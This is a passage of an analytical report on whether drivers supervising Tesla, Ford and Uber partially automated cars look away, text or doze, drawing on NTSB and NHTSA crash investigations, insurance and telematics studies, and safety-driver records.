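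A camera has an advantage over a torque sensor because drivers have to look at the road to stop a gaze warning, and looking at the road is at least part of supervising the car. They can still learn to look up just often enough to avoid warnings.

### Texting "depending on context"

In December 2025, an X user asked Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, whether the latest version of FSD let drivers text. Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" (Fortune, 2025). A month earlier, he had told shareholders that Tesla would allow texting within "a month or two", after looking at the safety statistics (Electrek, *Elon Musk claims Tesla FSD drivers can now text and drive*).

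Electrek took this to mean that Tesla had relaxed its phone warnings, probably at red lights or in slow traffic. Musk did not say when the warnings would stop, and Tesla's manual tells drivers not to use handheld devices with the system on. Even if the software allows it, texting at the wheel is illegal in almost every US state, and the driver remains responsible. Police in Illinois, Arizona and New York disagreed with Musk, according to *Elon Musk said Tesla FSD will let drivers use their phones* (McNamara, 2025). NHTSA does not appear to have responded publicly to Musk's statement.

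Drivers learn to dismiss reminders that come when nothing is wrong, as half of those in the Model 3 trial arguably did, so warnings that depend on traffic might be more effective because fewer would be unnecessary. But the car assesses traffic with the same cameras and software that the driver is there to check. If the software fails to detect a stopped lorry, it may also classify the road as clear enough for texting. Drivers will probably also treat the absence of a warning as permission to text, including on roads where Tesla did not intend to allow it.

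In 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse", and issued a software update to fix this. NHTSA opened an inquiry in 2024 into whether the update was adequate. By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or almost 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure doesn't measure whether drivers pay more attention after the update.

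### Owners who film themselves

By the summer of 2026, some owners were posting videos of themselves misusing FSD. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes drivers sleeping, playing games with a controller, watching live television and working on a laptop. Some boast of having defeated the camera. Tesla's terms forbid devices designed to defeat it, and the company may permanently disable FSD in cars where it finds them.

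In September, Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the US transportation secretary what regulators would do about sleeping Tesla drivers. He cited 43 videos that NBC News had collected, 17 of them from 2026, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). He also asked whether NHTSA had tested the driver monitoring under conditions that interfere with the camera.

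The videos show that people do these things and that the safeguards do not always stop them, but not how many people do them. One of NHTSA's current investigations covers 3.2 million Teslas equipped with FSD. The 43 videos could come from a few people showing off, or they could represent a much larger number of drivers who would never film themselves. Someone who nods off by accident is unlikely to have set up a camera first. Some clips may be staged.

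Police records avoid some of these problems, though officers catch only the drivers they notice. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that the NBC investigation also found 13 citations in California. In November, police in Ottawa charged a Model Y driver who had his or her eyes closed and hands off the wheel, according to Fadilpasic (2026), in *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel*. The penalty was 490 Canadian dollars.

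One owner who sleeps while FSD drives told NBC, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away." His comment is consistent with growing trust in the system, but one man's explanation can't show that this is common. Drivers can also use the system heavily without misusing it. In TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026), a full-time Uber driver estimates that he relies on it about 95% of the time, and nothing in the article indicates that he looks away.

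Krishnamoorthi also objected to a prompt that encourages drivers to "stay focused with FSD" when the car detects that they are drowsy. The prompt could lead a tired driver to carry on instead of stopping, and it relies on supervision by someone the car has just detected is unfit to supervise. For a driver who would keep going anyway, though, having the car steer may well be safer than drifting out of the lane.

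European regulators have added a knowledge test. The Dutch authority approved FSD in April 2026, and drivers there must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch it on. Five other EU countries have accepted the Dutch certificate. A quiz can correct the belief that the car needs no supervision, but it probably does little about habits that form later. The Model 3 volunteers had an hour and a half of training and still took their hands off the wheel more each week.

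### Whether cameras reduce phone use

It is still unclear whether gaze monitoring reduces phone use where wheel sensors did not. The Model 3 trial had no camera monitoring for comparison, and the Super Cruise glance data come from different drivers in different cars. Mueller and colleagues write that little is known about how any of these safeguards affect drivers in the long run, and that NHTSA is collecting data over several years on how they work in production cars.

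Tesla's switch to camera monitoring allows a useful comparison because many owners kept the same car and commute. Researchers with their own cameras in those cars could compare how often each person handled a phone before and after the update. They could not use Tesla's warnings as the measure, because the update changed what triggers a warning. They would also need to separate the effect of the new monitoring from that of improved driving software, which could make people more willing to pick up the phone while the camera made it harder. The cleanest test would compare owners who had the same driving software but received the camera update at different times.

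## Whether these lapses lead to crashes

If the car is driving well, a driver who looks away from the road may be at no greater risk than an attentive person driving manually, because the car keeps its lane and its following distance whether or not anyone is watching. On this view, texting with the automation on does little harm, even though it looks alarming on video.

Whether this is right depends on how often the car makes an error that would end in a crash if nobody stepped in, and on how many of those errors the driver fails to correct:

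crashes per mile = dangerous errors per mile × share of errors the driver fails to correct.

In a hypothetical example, an attentive manual driver crashes once in a million miles. If an automated car makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 miles, the supervising driver has to correct 99 of every 100 errors to match that crash rate. If the car makes one only every two million miles, it would crash less often than the manual driver even if its supervising driver were asleep.

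A low average error rate for the car is not quite enough to prevent crashes, because drivers choose when to look away and tend to do it when the road is quiet. The car therefore has to be reliable on quiet roads, or drivers have to be able to tell when it isn't.

Even if the objection holds, lapses can still cause crashes. A distracted driver in a car with very good automation might be safer than an attentive person driving manually, but still crash more often than an attentive driver in the same automated car.

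### Crashes that federal investigators examined

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot collided with an articulated lorry near Williston, Florida, in the first fatal crash of a partially automated car that the NTSB investigated. The NTSB concluded that the driver was inattentive and that the way he used Autopilot indicated that he relied on it too much and did not understand its limits, as summarised in its report on a later crash, *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*.

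On 23 March 2018, a 38-year-old software engineer was commuting through Mountain View, California, in a Tesla Model X with Autopilot on. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), the car began steering left 5.9 seconds before impact, into the paved triangle between his lane and an exit lane. Two seconds later it no longer detected a car ahead and began to speed up. It hit the end of a concrete barrier at 71 mph, killing him. The car gave no collision warning, and neither the car nor the driver braked.

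A strategy game was open in the foreground on the driver's phone. The phone had used an average of 204 kilobytes of data a minute over the last 11.5 minutes, about what online play requires, and its logs showed that the game was active during his commute every day that week. His wife said he never played while driving, and the logs cannot show whether he was holding the phone.

His earlier trips provide the most useful evidence. The car had steered left in the same way on 27 February and 19 March, apparently at the same place, and both times he had his hands on the wheel and corrected it within two seconds. So the same driver corrected the same error when he was paying attention. He texted a friend on 19 March that Autopilot had almost led him to hit the median again, so he also knew that it could happen. The NTSB inferred the location of the earlier incidents from his routine because the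 logs had no GPS data, but it is hard to find a closer comparison in any real crash.

Inattention was not the only factor in his death. Eleven days earlier, a Toyota Prius had hit the same barrier and crushed the cushion in front of it, and nobody had replaced the cushion. The Prius driver survived, and the NTSB found that the Tesla driver most likely would have too if the cushion had been working.

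Two months before the Mountain View crash, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Culver City, California, hit a fire engine parked across its lane with its emergency lights on, but nobody was hurt. The vehicle in front of the Tesla had blocked the view until it changed lanes three to four seconds before impact. The Tesla then accelerated from 21 to 31 mph, and its collision warning came half a second before it hit the fire engine.

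An attentive driver would probably have had time to stop. Judging by the logged speeds, the fire engine was at least 115 feet away when it came into view. Someone who took 1.5 seconds to react would have travelled about 50 feet before braking and needed roughly 30 more to stop if they braked firmly. But the car had detected no hand on the wheel for 3 minutes and 41 seconds, and the driver never braked. He said he had been having coffee and a bagel, and told police the radio had distracted him. A witness thought he was looking down at a phone. His phone records showed no calls or texts, but they did not cover apps, so the investigation could not determine whether he had been using the phone.

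### Two crashes with a camera watching the driver

Both Teslas checked only whether the driver's hands were on the wheel. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes involving Ford Mustang Mach-Es, whose BlueCruise system uses a camera to check where the driver is looking.

In San Antonio, Texas, on the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E travelling at 75 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway, killing the Honda's driver. The road gave a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds. The Ford's driver was following directions on the centre screen to a charging station. The car had warned him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. One part of the crash report says he looked ahead for no more than 0.4 seconds in total during the last five seconds, while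 another part says about one second.

The monitoring system still classed him as attentive for all five seconds. It warned drivers only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a 0.2-second look at the road was enough to restart the count. Drivers can easily miss a rare hazard in such a short look. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people saw brief clips of road scenes, only 1% of which contained a hazard. They missed the sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time.

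An attentive driver would have had less than twelve seconds to respond, because it is hard to tell from far away that a car is stationary. The driver of a Chevrolet ahead of the Ford, who was controlling her speed herself, narrowly avoided the Honda by changing lanes. But a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard can stop from 75 mph in about 360 feet, so an attentive driver would still have had plenty of time to stop.

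The second crash happened in Philadelphia at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024. A Mach-E doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone hit a stopped Hyundai and pushed it into a Toyota. The drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota died. BlueCruise's camera recorded the Mach-E's driver as looking ahead for the last five seconds before the crash. But a still image from that camera shows her holding what looks like a phone above the steering wheel, and the system could not distinguish looking at a phone there from looking at the road.

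The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence about phones, because the NTSB estimates that the driver's blood alcohol was about twice the legal limit. It is also unclear how long before impact she could have seen the Hyundai. The road allowed a view of at least 524 feet, or about five seconds at her speed, which would have been enough to stop. But another car swerved out of her lane at some point before the crash. If that car blocked her view until two seconds before impact, when she was 209 feet away, even an attentive driver could not have stopped.

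| Crash | Evidence of inattention | Time to see the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain View, 2018 | Game open on phone; no correction | 5.9 seconds from the steering error |
| Culver City, 2018 | No hand detected for 3 minutes 41 seconds; eating, radio or possibly phone | 3 to 4 seconds |
| San Antonio, 2024 | Looking at the centre screen; two recent warnings | About 12 seconds |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | Phone-like object in hand; alcohol | At most about 5 seconds |

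In all four crashes, as in Tempe, the car failed to deal with something that an attentive person could plausibly have noticed. At least one of these failures was predictable. Above 65 mph, the Mach-E's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for stationary vehicles. Ford designed it this way because the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard for no reason is also dangerous. The owner's manual doesn't mention the 65 mph limit, so drivers have no good way of knowing that it is risky to stop watching the road on an empty motorway at night.

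Ford told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", KTVZ reports. This is compatible with the NTSB's account that the system mostly worked as Ford had designed it. The cars' emergency braking did not activate in either crash, and Ford said it would not expect current systems to recognise a stationary car when approaching it at that speed in the dark.

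Better emergency braking would strengthen the objection. From September 2029, a US rule will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph and to at least brake for one at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculates that if a car that just meets the 62 mph requirement braked from the same distance at 74 mph, it would hit the stopped vehicle at about 39 mph. The driver's lapse would be just as long, but the risk of serious or fatal injury would fall from about 76% to under 1%.

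### The regulator's analysis of Autopilot crashes

Investigators choose which crashes to study in depth, so a handful of reports can't show what is typical. NHTSA looked at many more crashes. By 2022, it had found that in the crashes into emergency vehicles it had on video, Tesla drivers should have been able to see the vehicle for an average of eight seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2022). Many of the drivers had their hands on the wheel.

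NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 reported crashes up to August 2023 in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA set aside 165 of them because another vehicle was at fault, 131 because it could not determine what had happened, and 81 because Autopilot was not fully engaged or had nothing to do with the crash. In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and 14 people died in those 211 crashes.

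NHTSA studied 143 of the 211 frontal crashes in detail. For 109 of them, it had enough data to work out how long before the crash an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

The hazard was therefore visible for five seconds or more in 59 of the 109 crashes, or 54%. NHTSA also examined what drivers did in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

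The Autopilot crashes look more like the result of long lapses than of badly timed short ones. An attentive supervisor might brake late while waiting to see whether the car would brake, but few people watching the road would wait five seconds. In manual driving, most of the rear-end crashes in the large American study followed a glance away from the road of less than two seconds, though the two sets of crashes are not directly comparable.

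The analysis leaves out drivers who noticed the hazard and braked in time, so it cannot show how often a lapse leads to a crash. It also leaves out similar crashes in manual driving. It shows that many of the Autopilot crashes were avoidable, but not whether Autopilot caused more crashes than it prevented.

In another 55 of the crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, the driver seems to have accidentally switched off the automatic steering by turning the wheel, while cruise control stayed on. In 43 of these, the car crashed within five seconds. Other carmakers' systems let the driver steer for a moment and then resumed lane centering automatically. NHTSA argues that Autopilot's design could discourage drivers from getting involved, and calls Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak monitoring with a system that people could use so freely.

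NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, after the Autopilot recall. In its closing summary, the agency reported that foreseeable driver misuse played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes. All the crashes it analyzed happened before the recall's software update, which makes its follow-up inquiry into the recall relevant here.

The visibility figures also leave out Full Self-Driving, because NHTSA put 75 crashes involving a test version, one of them fatal, in a separate category. Today's version works on city streets and monitors drivers mainly by camera, so both the car's errors and the drivers' lapses may be quite different. NHTSA's current investigation of Full Self-Driving should eventually provide better evidence about this version.

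### Crash rates with and without partial automation

Crash investigations miss the crashes that automation prevents. Comparing crash rates for large numbers of cars can account for both the crashes automation contributes to and those it prevents. In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), used this approach and found little evidence that partial automation reduces crashes.

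HLDI analyzed insurance claims and found that Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles (IIHS, 2024). Adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation system, made no further difference. BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017 with adaptive cruise control also had fewer of these claims, but partial automation brought no statistically significant further reduction.

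The claims data did not include whether the system was on at the time of the crash or what kind of road the car was on, which could hide a real effect. Suppose that a tenth of a car's crashes would happen in conditions where the driver has the automation on. If automation cut those crashes by half or increased them by half, total crashes would fall or rise by only 5%, which would be hard to detect. The HLDI result therefore does not rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

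Jessica Cicchino of IIHS tried to avoid this problem by using police-reported crashes from 17 states. She counted only crash types that partial automation might prevent, and separated motorways and similar roads from other roads. The initial results seemed to favour automation. Compared with Rogues that had no crash avoidance features, those with emergency braking and adaptive cruise control had 54% fewer front-to-rear crashes, and those with ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer. The ProPILOT cars therefore had about 17% fewer than the cars with adaptive cruise control (0.38 / 0.46 ≈ 0.83).

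But the apparent benefit was just as large on slower roads, where drivers have little reason to use ProPILOT. Below 37 mph, its lane centering works only when there is a vehicle to follow. Something else about the cars or their drivers was therefore probably responsible. Better headlights are one possible explanation, because Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have them and the difference in crash rates was greatest in the dark. For the BMWs, Cicchino could study only crashes in which the car left its lane, and she found no significant effect on any type of road.

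These results suggest that lapses under automation were not causing a great many extra crashes, since cars with the system did not look worse on motorways. Nor did they look clearly better there than on other roads, as they should have if the automation were making up for its drivers' lapses and adding a large benefit. The cars are now at least seven years old, though, and newer systems may be better at driving but may also tempt people to look away for longer.

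### Why carmakers' own figures are hard to compare

Unlike Cicchino's data, Tesla's published crash rates separate driving with Autopilot on from driving with it off. Tesla usually reports these rates as miles driven per crash that sets off an airbag or a similar device. But drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile, and this alone can make Autopilot look much safer.

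In an invented example, cars crash once every four million miles on motorways and once every million miles on other roads, with or without automation.

| | Automation on | Manual driving |
|---|---|---|
| Share of miles on motorways | 90% | 30% |
| Crashes per million miles | 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.325 | 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.775 |
| Miles per crash | 3.1 million | 1.3 million |

In this example, automated driving seems 2.4 times as safe even though it has no effect. Separating the figures by type of road would correct this error, but other biases would remain. Drivers also switch the system off in heavy rain or roadworks, which leaves the harder miles to manual driving. People who use it a lot may also differ from other owners in age, experience or caution.

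Tesla's rate is also hard to compare with a national average. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes, so comparing Tesla's airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes would make a Tesla with an average record seem more than five times as safe as other cars. Tesla does not learn of every crash, because a car may have no mobile signal or may lose its antenna in the impact.

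Comparing the number of crashes each company reports is no better, and it makes Tesla look worse than it should. Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on in the 30 seconds beforehand. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439, about 85% of the total, and Ford had reported 35, according to the NTSB. Tesla learned of 83% of the crashes it reported from data the cars sent automatically. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB contacted the company.

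### Why crash records understate phone use

Even a complete list of crashes would not show how many involved a phone. The IIHS telematics study matched nearly 17,000 crashes detected by safe-driving apps from 2021 to 2024 with police reports from four states. It found phone use before far more crashes than police had recorded. The table shows what each source recorded. The telematics data cover the 30 seconds before impact.

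| | Two-vehicle, telematics | Two-vehicle, police | Single-vehicle, telematics | Single-vehicle, police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls | 106 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Handling the phone | 590 | 17 | 49 | 3 |
| Screen unlocked, not touched | 534 | 15 | 52 | 5 |
| Total | 1,230 | 39 | 107 | 9 |
| Share of crashes | 8.0% | 0.3% | 6.9% | 0.6% |

IIHS's estimate that police undercount phone use by a factor of at least seven is cautious. By these totals, telematics recorded about 32 times as much phone use as police did in two-vehicle crashes and 12 times as much in single-vehicle crashes. The police and telematics records matched on what the driver was doing with the phone in only three crashes.

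Police miss phone use because drivers are reluctant to admit it, witnesses can rarely see it, and an officer may have no reason to record a use that is legal in that state. The telematics figures may be too high because the researchers could not tell whether anyone was looking at an unlocked screen. But in most two-vehicle crashes the data may cover only one of the drivers, so the share in which either was using a phone could be higher than 8%.

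The study also does not show that the phones caused the crashes. To estimate the added risk, researchers would need to know how often the same drivers used their phones in ordinary 30-second stretches of driving. If the drivers used them in about 8% of those stretches too, the figures would not be evidence of extra risk.

None of these data are specific to automated driving, but there is no reason to think police detect phone use any better when the car is steering itself. The federal investigations were far more thorough, yet their phone evidence was still often incomplete. Investigators in Mountain View had logs from the phone itself, but in Philadelphia they could not examine the driver's phone, and in San Antonio they never obtained the records for the driver's second phone.

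The car's data are often missing too. US rules do not require event recorders to store whether a Level 2 system was on, and in 2025 NHTSA dropped a plan that might have led to such a requirement. The NTSB writes that without Ford's help, neither it nor the local police could have determined that the two Mach-Es were in BlueCruise mode. To count crashes that involve both a phone and automation, researchers need the phone's log and the car's log for the same few seconds, but they seldom have either.

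## Phone use and dozing among paid safety drivers

Paid safety drivers have stronger reasons than car owners to keep watching the road. Their employers train them, forbid them to use a phone and can dismiss them if they do. But they supervise for hours at a stretch, and they can't switch the automation off for the rest of the trip when they get bored. They could plausibly lapse either less or more often than owners.

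The public evidence is too thin to show how common phone use and dozing are among paid safety drivers. Most of it comes from the investigation of Uber after the Tempe crash, passengers' accounts and a lawsuit. None of these sources samples ordinary shifts the way naturalistic studies sample owners' ordinary trips. Regulators also asked little of companies. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that NTSB investigators found Arizona had collected no information from companies to monitor the safety of their tests. NHTSA's guidance at the time only encouraged companies to "consider whether it is reasonable and appropriate" to monitor drivers' engagement.

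### Eighteen phone violations at Uber

Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 safety drivers who had broken its phone ban, according to the NTSB. Uber's rules put phone use at the wheel in the most serious of three classes of infraction, for which the penalty was dismissal, but the company dismissed only nine of the drivers and retrained the other nine.

These figures do not give a rate of phone use, because Uber recorded a check of cabin video only when managers found an infraction. Uber told investigators that managers picked videos at random, but it could not document how often they did so. It also acknowledged that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation.

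Uber employed 254 safety drivers in Tempe at the time of the crash. If all 18 drivers caught using phones came from that group, Uber caught about 7% of its Tempe drivers. The percentage caught across all sites was probably lower, because Uber also tested in four other places. If managers caught only one in four phone users, a 7% catch rate would mean that 28% of drivers used phones. If they caught one in ten, the share would be 71%. Dividing 18 by the number of drivers whose video managers watched would probably overstate phone use, because managers mostly watched drivers whom somebody already suspected.

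The figures show that more than one driver used a phone at the wheel. They also suggest that a clean record at Uber was little evidence that a driver had followed the rules. Vasquez had a clean record, but investigators found no evidence that anyone at the company had looked at her cabin video before the crash. Uber was similarly lax about drug testing. It never tested her, even after the crash, when its policy required a test.

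### From two people in the car to one

When Vasquez joined Uber in June 2017, each test car still carried a second person, who followed the car's path on a laptop and tagged events while the driver watched the road. Vasquez first trained as a tagger. Uber merged the two jobs in September and October, about five months before the crash, and on 25 October it began training her to operate the car alone.

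Uber said the change let it run more test cars, and that a new tablet had made tagging simple enough for the driver to do. While the car was moving, the tablet accepted only notes that took one or two touches. The NTSB agreed that tagging had become simpler, but concluded that the driver now had more to do and occasionally had to look away from the road to do it.

Vasquez was not using the tablet before the crash, so losing the second person probably mattered more than the extra task. A colleague in the passenger seat could have spotted Herzberg or told Vasquez to stop looking down.

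A second person may help less in practice than in theory. If two people each look away from the road a third of the time, independently of each other, both are looking away only a ninth of the time. But the tagger had a laptop to read, two people can get absorbed in the same conversation, and each may leave the watching to the other, as some participants on the German test track may have done with the safety driver beside them.

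The staffing change also made violations harder to find. Uber relied on its drivers to report themselves and each other, and a driver working alone had no colleague to notice phone use. In November 2017, Uber also stopped carrying passengers in its test cars, which left only a camera whose recordings managers seldom watched. The 18 violations occurred both before and after the staffing change. Even if Uber had caught fewer people after October, that would not show that its drivers were using their phones less.

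### Uber's reforms

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018, with two people in each car again. The person in the driver's seat now only had to watch the road and take over when necessary. The other did the tagging and had explicit instructions to act as a second monitor.

After the crash, Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and required a break after two hours. Drivers could previously go four and a half hours without a break, although the company recommended one every two and a half hours. Uber also took its phone policy out of a general booklet and had each driver sign it separately.

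Uber's new cabin camera sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds. It also sent a report to a supervisor, even if the driver looked up immediately after the chime, and the supervisor then reviewed the video. By contrast, drivers can usually cancel the attention reminders in their own cars without anyone else finding out.

The system would almost certainly have caught Vasquez's 26.5-second look 23.5 minutes before the crash. A supervisor who saw the report immediately could have ended the drive. A review after the shift would have come too late, but the chime alone might have made Vasquez put away whatever she was looking at.

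There is no good evidence of how well the reforms worked. The NTSB concluded only that adding a second person and live monitoring "begins to address" the failures in oversight. Uber made the changes together, so no one could have told which one caused any fall in violations. It also made the driving much easier. As of November 2019, it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. A crash at that speed is less likely to kill anyone, but the work must have been monotonous, since a driver could do up to 50 laps in the two hours before a break.

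### Drivers who fall asleep

Phone bans do not help a driver who cannot stay awake. An alert may be enough to get a distracted driver to put the phone down and watch the road, but it does not make a sleepy driver less sleepy for long. The remedies for sleepiness are shorter shifts, rest and permission to stop.

Before the crash, Uber had done little about driver fatigue. Its only communication on the subject was a February 2018 memo reminding supervisors that tired drivers should go home if necessary and would not be disciplined for it. IEEE Spectrum notes that the cabin video shows Vasquez occasionally yawning, but people also yawn when they are bored. The NTSB found no evidence that she was fatigued, which makes the Tempe crash a case of distraction.

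The clearest public case of a paid driver dozing comes from Tesla's ride-hailing service in the San Francisco Bay Area, where an employee sits in the driver's seat of cars running a Level 2 system. In November 2025, a passenger posted a video of the driver asleep, head down, while the car was moving. The passenger, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla Robotaxi ‘safety driver’ caught sleeping on video*, wrote that the driver fell asleep at least three times during the ride and that the car's attention alert woke him each time. The passenger reported this to Tesla through the app and had not heard back after more than a week.

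Another Reddit user, quoted in Futurism's *Passenger Alarmed When Tesla Robotaxi “Safety” Driver Falls Completely Asleep*, claimed to have had the same driver on an hour-long trip that started at 7 a.m. The user said the driver was asleep for most of the way. This user had also complained to Tesla.

The video is good evidence of one nap, but the evidence for the other two naps and the second trip comes from what strangers wrote online. If both accounts are accurate, the driver was dangerously sleepy on more than one trip, which suggests a cause in his working hours, his health or his life outside work. Neither passenger could know how long he had been on shift. A 7 a.m. trip could have been at the start of a day shift or the end of a night shift.

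The alerts probably shortened each nap, but they came after the driver had fallen asleep. Electrek argues that the car's drowsiness detection should have warned him earlier and suggested that he stop. The alerts also didn't keep him awake for the rest of the ride, since they had to wake him three times. Somebody needed to take him off the road after the first time, and only the passengers seem to have tried to arrange that.

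Owners also fall asleep. KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* reports that a 22-year-old from Sacramento told authorities he had nodded off with his Tesla in self-driving mode before it hit a patrol car. Such cases don't show whether owners or paid safety drivers doze more often.

Which lapses become public also depends on who is in the car. A passenger in the back seat can easily see a driver slumped over the wheel, but may not see a phone in the driver's lap. Uber's records come from a search for rule-breaking, and its list of phone violations did not include falling asleep. The difference between these reports is therefore not good evidence that Uber's drivers were more prone to phone use and Tesla's are more prone to sleep.

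### One manager for 38 test cars

In July 2026, news outlets reported a lawsuit by Javier Medrano, who had managed Tesla's Full Self-Driving test fleet in Houston. His duties included checking camera footage and riding along with drivers every week. According to Electrek's *Tesla self-driving manager describes scary conditions in robotaxi testing*, he alleges that Tesla raised his load from 15 cars and their operators to 38, running around the clock, although its own safety standard was one manager for every 15 operators. Tesla dismissed him in May 2025. He is representing himself, his claims are unproven, and Tesla has not commented publicly.

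If the allegation is right, a manager who spent 80 hours a week watching cabin video at normal speed would have seen only 1.3% of it, because 38 cars running day and night produce 6,384 hours of video a week. Keeping to the standard of 15 cars would have raised the share only to 3.2%. Uber's supervisors rarely watched the video even though there were 16 of them for 254 Tempe drivers, close to the ratio that Medrano says Tesla required. A company with a fleet of this size needs software to pick out the clips that a supervisor should see, as Uber's later system did.

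Medrano, the manager in this case, says he was "physically asleep" when he took an operator's call about a test car's collision at 2:05 a.m. on 30 March 2025. He says he gave unsafe guidance and later could not remember it. The reports of the lawsuit contain no accusation that any operator dozed or used a phone. They also differ on working hours. According to Electrek, the test drivers averaged 60 to 80 hours a week, whereas Richman (2026), in *Ex-Tesla Manager Labels Self-Driving Car Tests 'Highly Dangerous' In New Lawsuit*, writes that Medrano himself worked up to 80, so the figure cannot be used to judge how tired the drivers were.

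According to The Next Web's *Tesla whistleblower describes dangerous understaffing while testing Full Self-Driving in Houston*, these drivers deliberately took the cars into dangerous situations and intervened only at the last possible moment, to produce training data. A driver who sees the car get into trouble every day is probably less likely to become complacent than an owner whose car seldom makes mistakes, but intervening so late leaves no time to recover from a lapse in attention.

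Injuries remind some test drivers at other companies that their cars make mistakes. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) describes at least 24 injuries to test drivers that Waymo and Zoox reported in 2024 and 2025, mostly from sudden braking and swerving. One Waymo driver's hand was hurt when the steering wheel spun and caught it. The injuries are not evidence of inattention, and the hand injury suggests that keeping hands just over the wheel, as Uber's drivers had to, can be risky.

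### How paid drivers differ from owners

| | Paid safety drivers | Owners |
|---|---|---|
| Time at the wheel | Hours per shift; up to ten a day at Uber before the crash | Usually one trip at a time |
| Routes | Set by the employer, often the same loop | Chosen by the driver, often the same commute |
| Rules on phones | The law and the employer, with dismissal possible | The law and the car's reminders |
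| Cabin video | An employer can watch it | Usually nobody watches it |

A cabin camera does not stop people from lapsing if they have little reason to think anyone will watch the recording. Uber found its 18 violations on cabin video, and Vasquez looked down repeatedly in front of the same kind of camera.

Google had a similar experience. In 2012, it lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees for the motorway part of their commutes. According to the company's 2015 account, these volunteers had promised in writing to pay attention the whole time and knew they were on camera, but their attention slipped within weeks. One turned round at 65 mph to look for a laptop in the back. They weren't working long shifts, so their behaviour is anecdotal evidence that people can lapse despite an employer's rules and camera even when they aren't tired from a day of supervising.

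The evidence shows only that some people break their employers' rules. Uber's drivers may still have used their phones much less than owners do. To find out, researchers would need randomly chosen video of both groups on similar roads.

Repeated routes may matter, but they do not clearly separate the two groups. Within a few months, a commuter has driven the same route as many times as Vasquez had driven hers. Test drivers, unlike commuters, repeat the route several times in one shift. Comparing a driver's first lap of the evening with the fifth would help show whether this makes lapses more common.

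Long shifts may well cause dozing, but the two best-known cases can't be used to test this. Vasquez had been driving for about 45 minutes when the car hit Herzberg, and the Tesla driver's hours are unknown. Companies that log gaze alerts could count them for each hour of a shift. Sleepy drivers should close their eyes more towards the end, while drivers with a phone habit could be looking at their phones in the first ten minutes.
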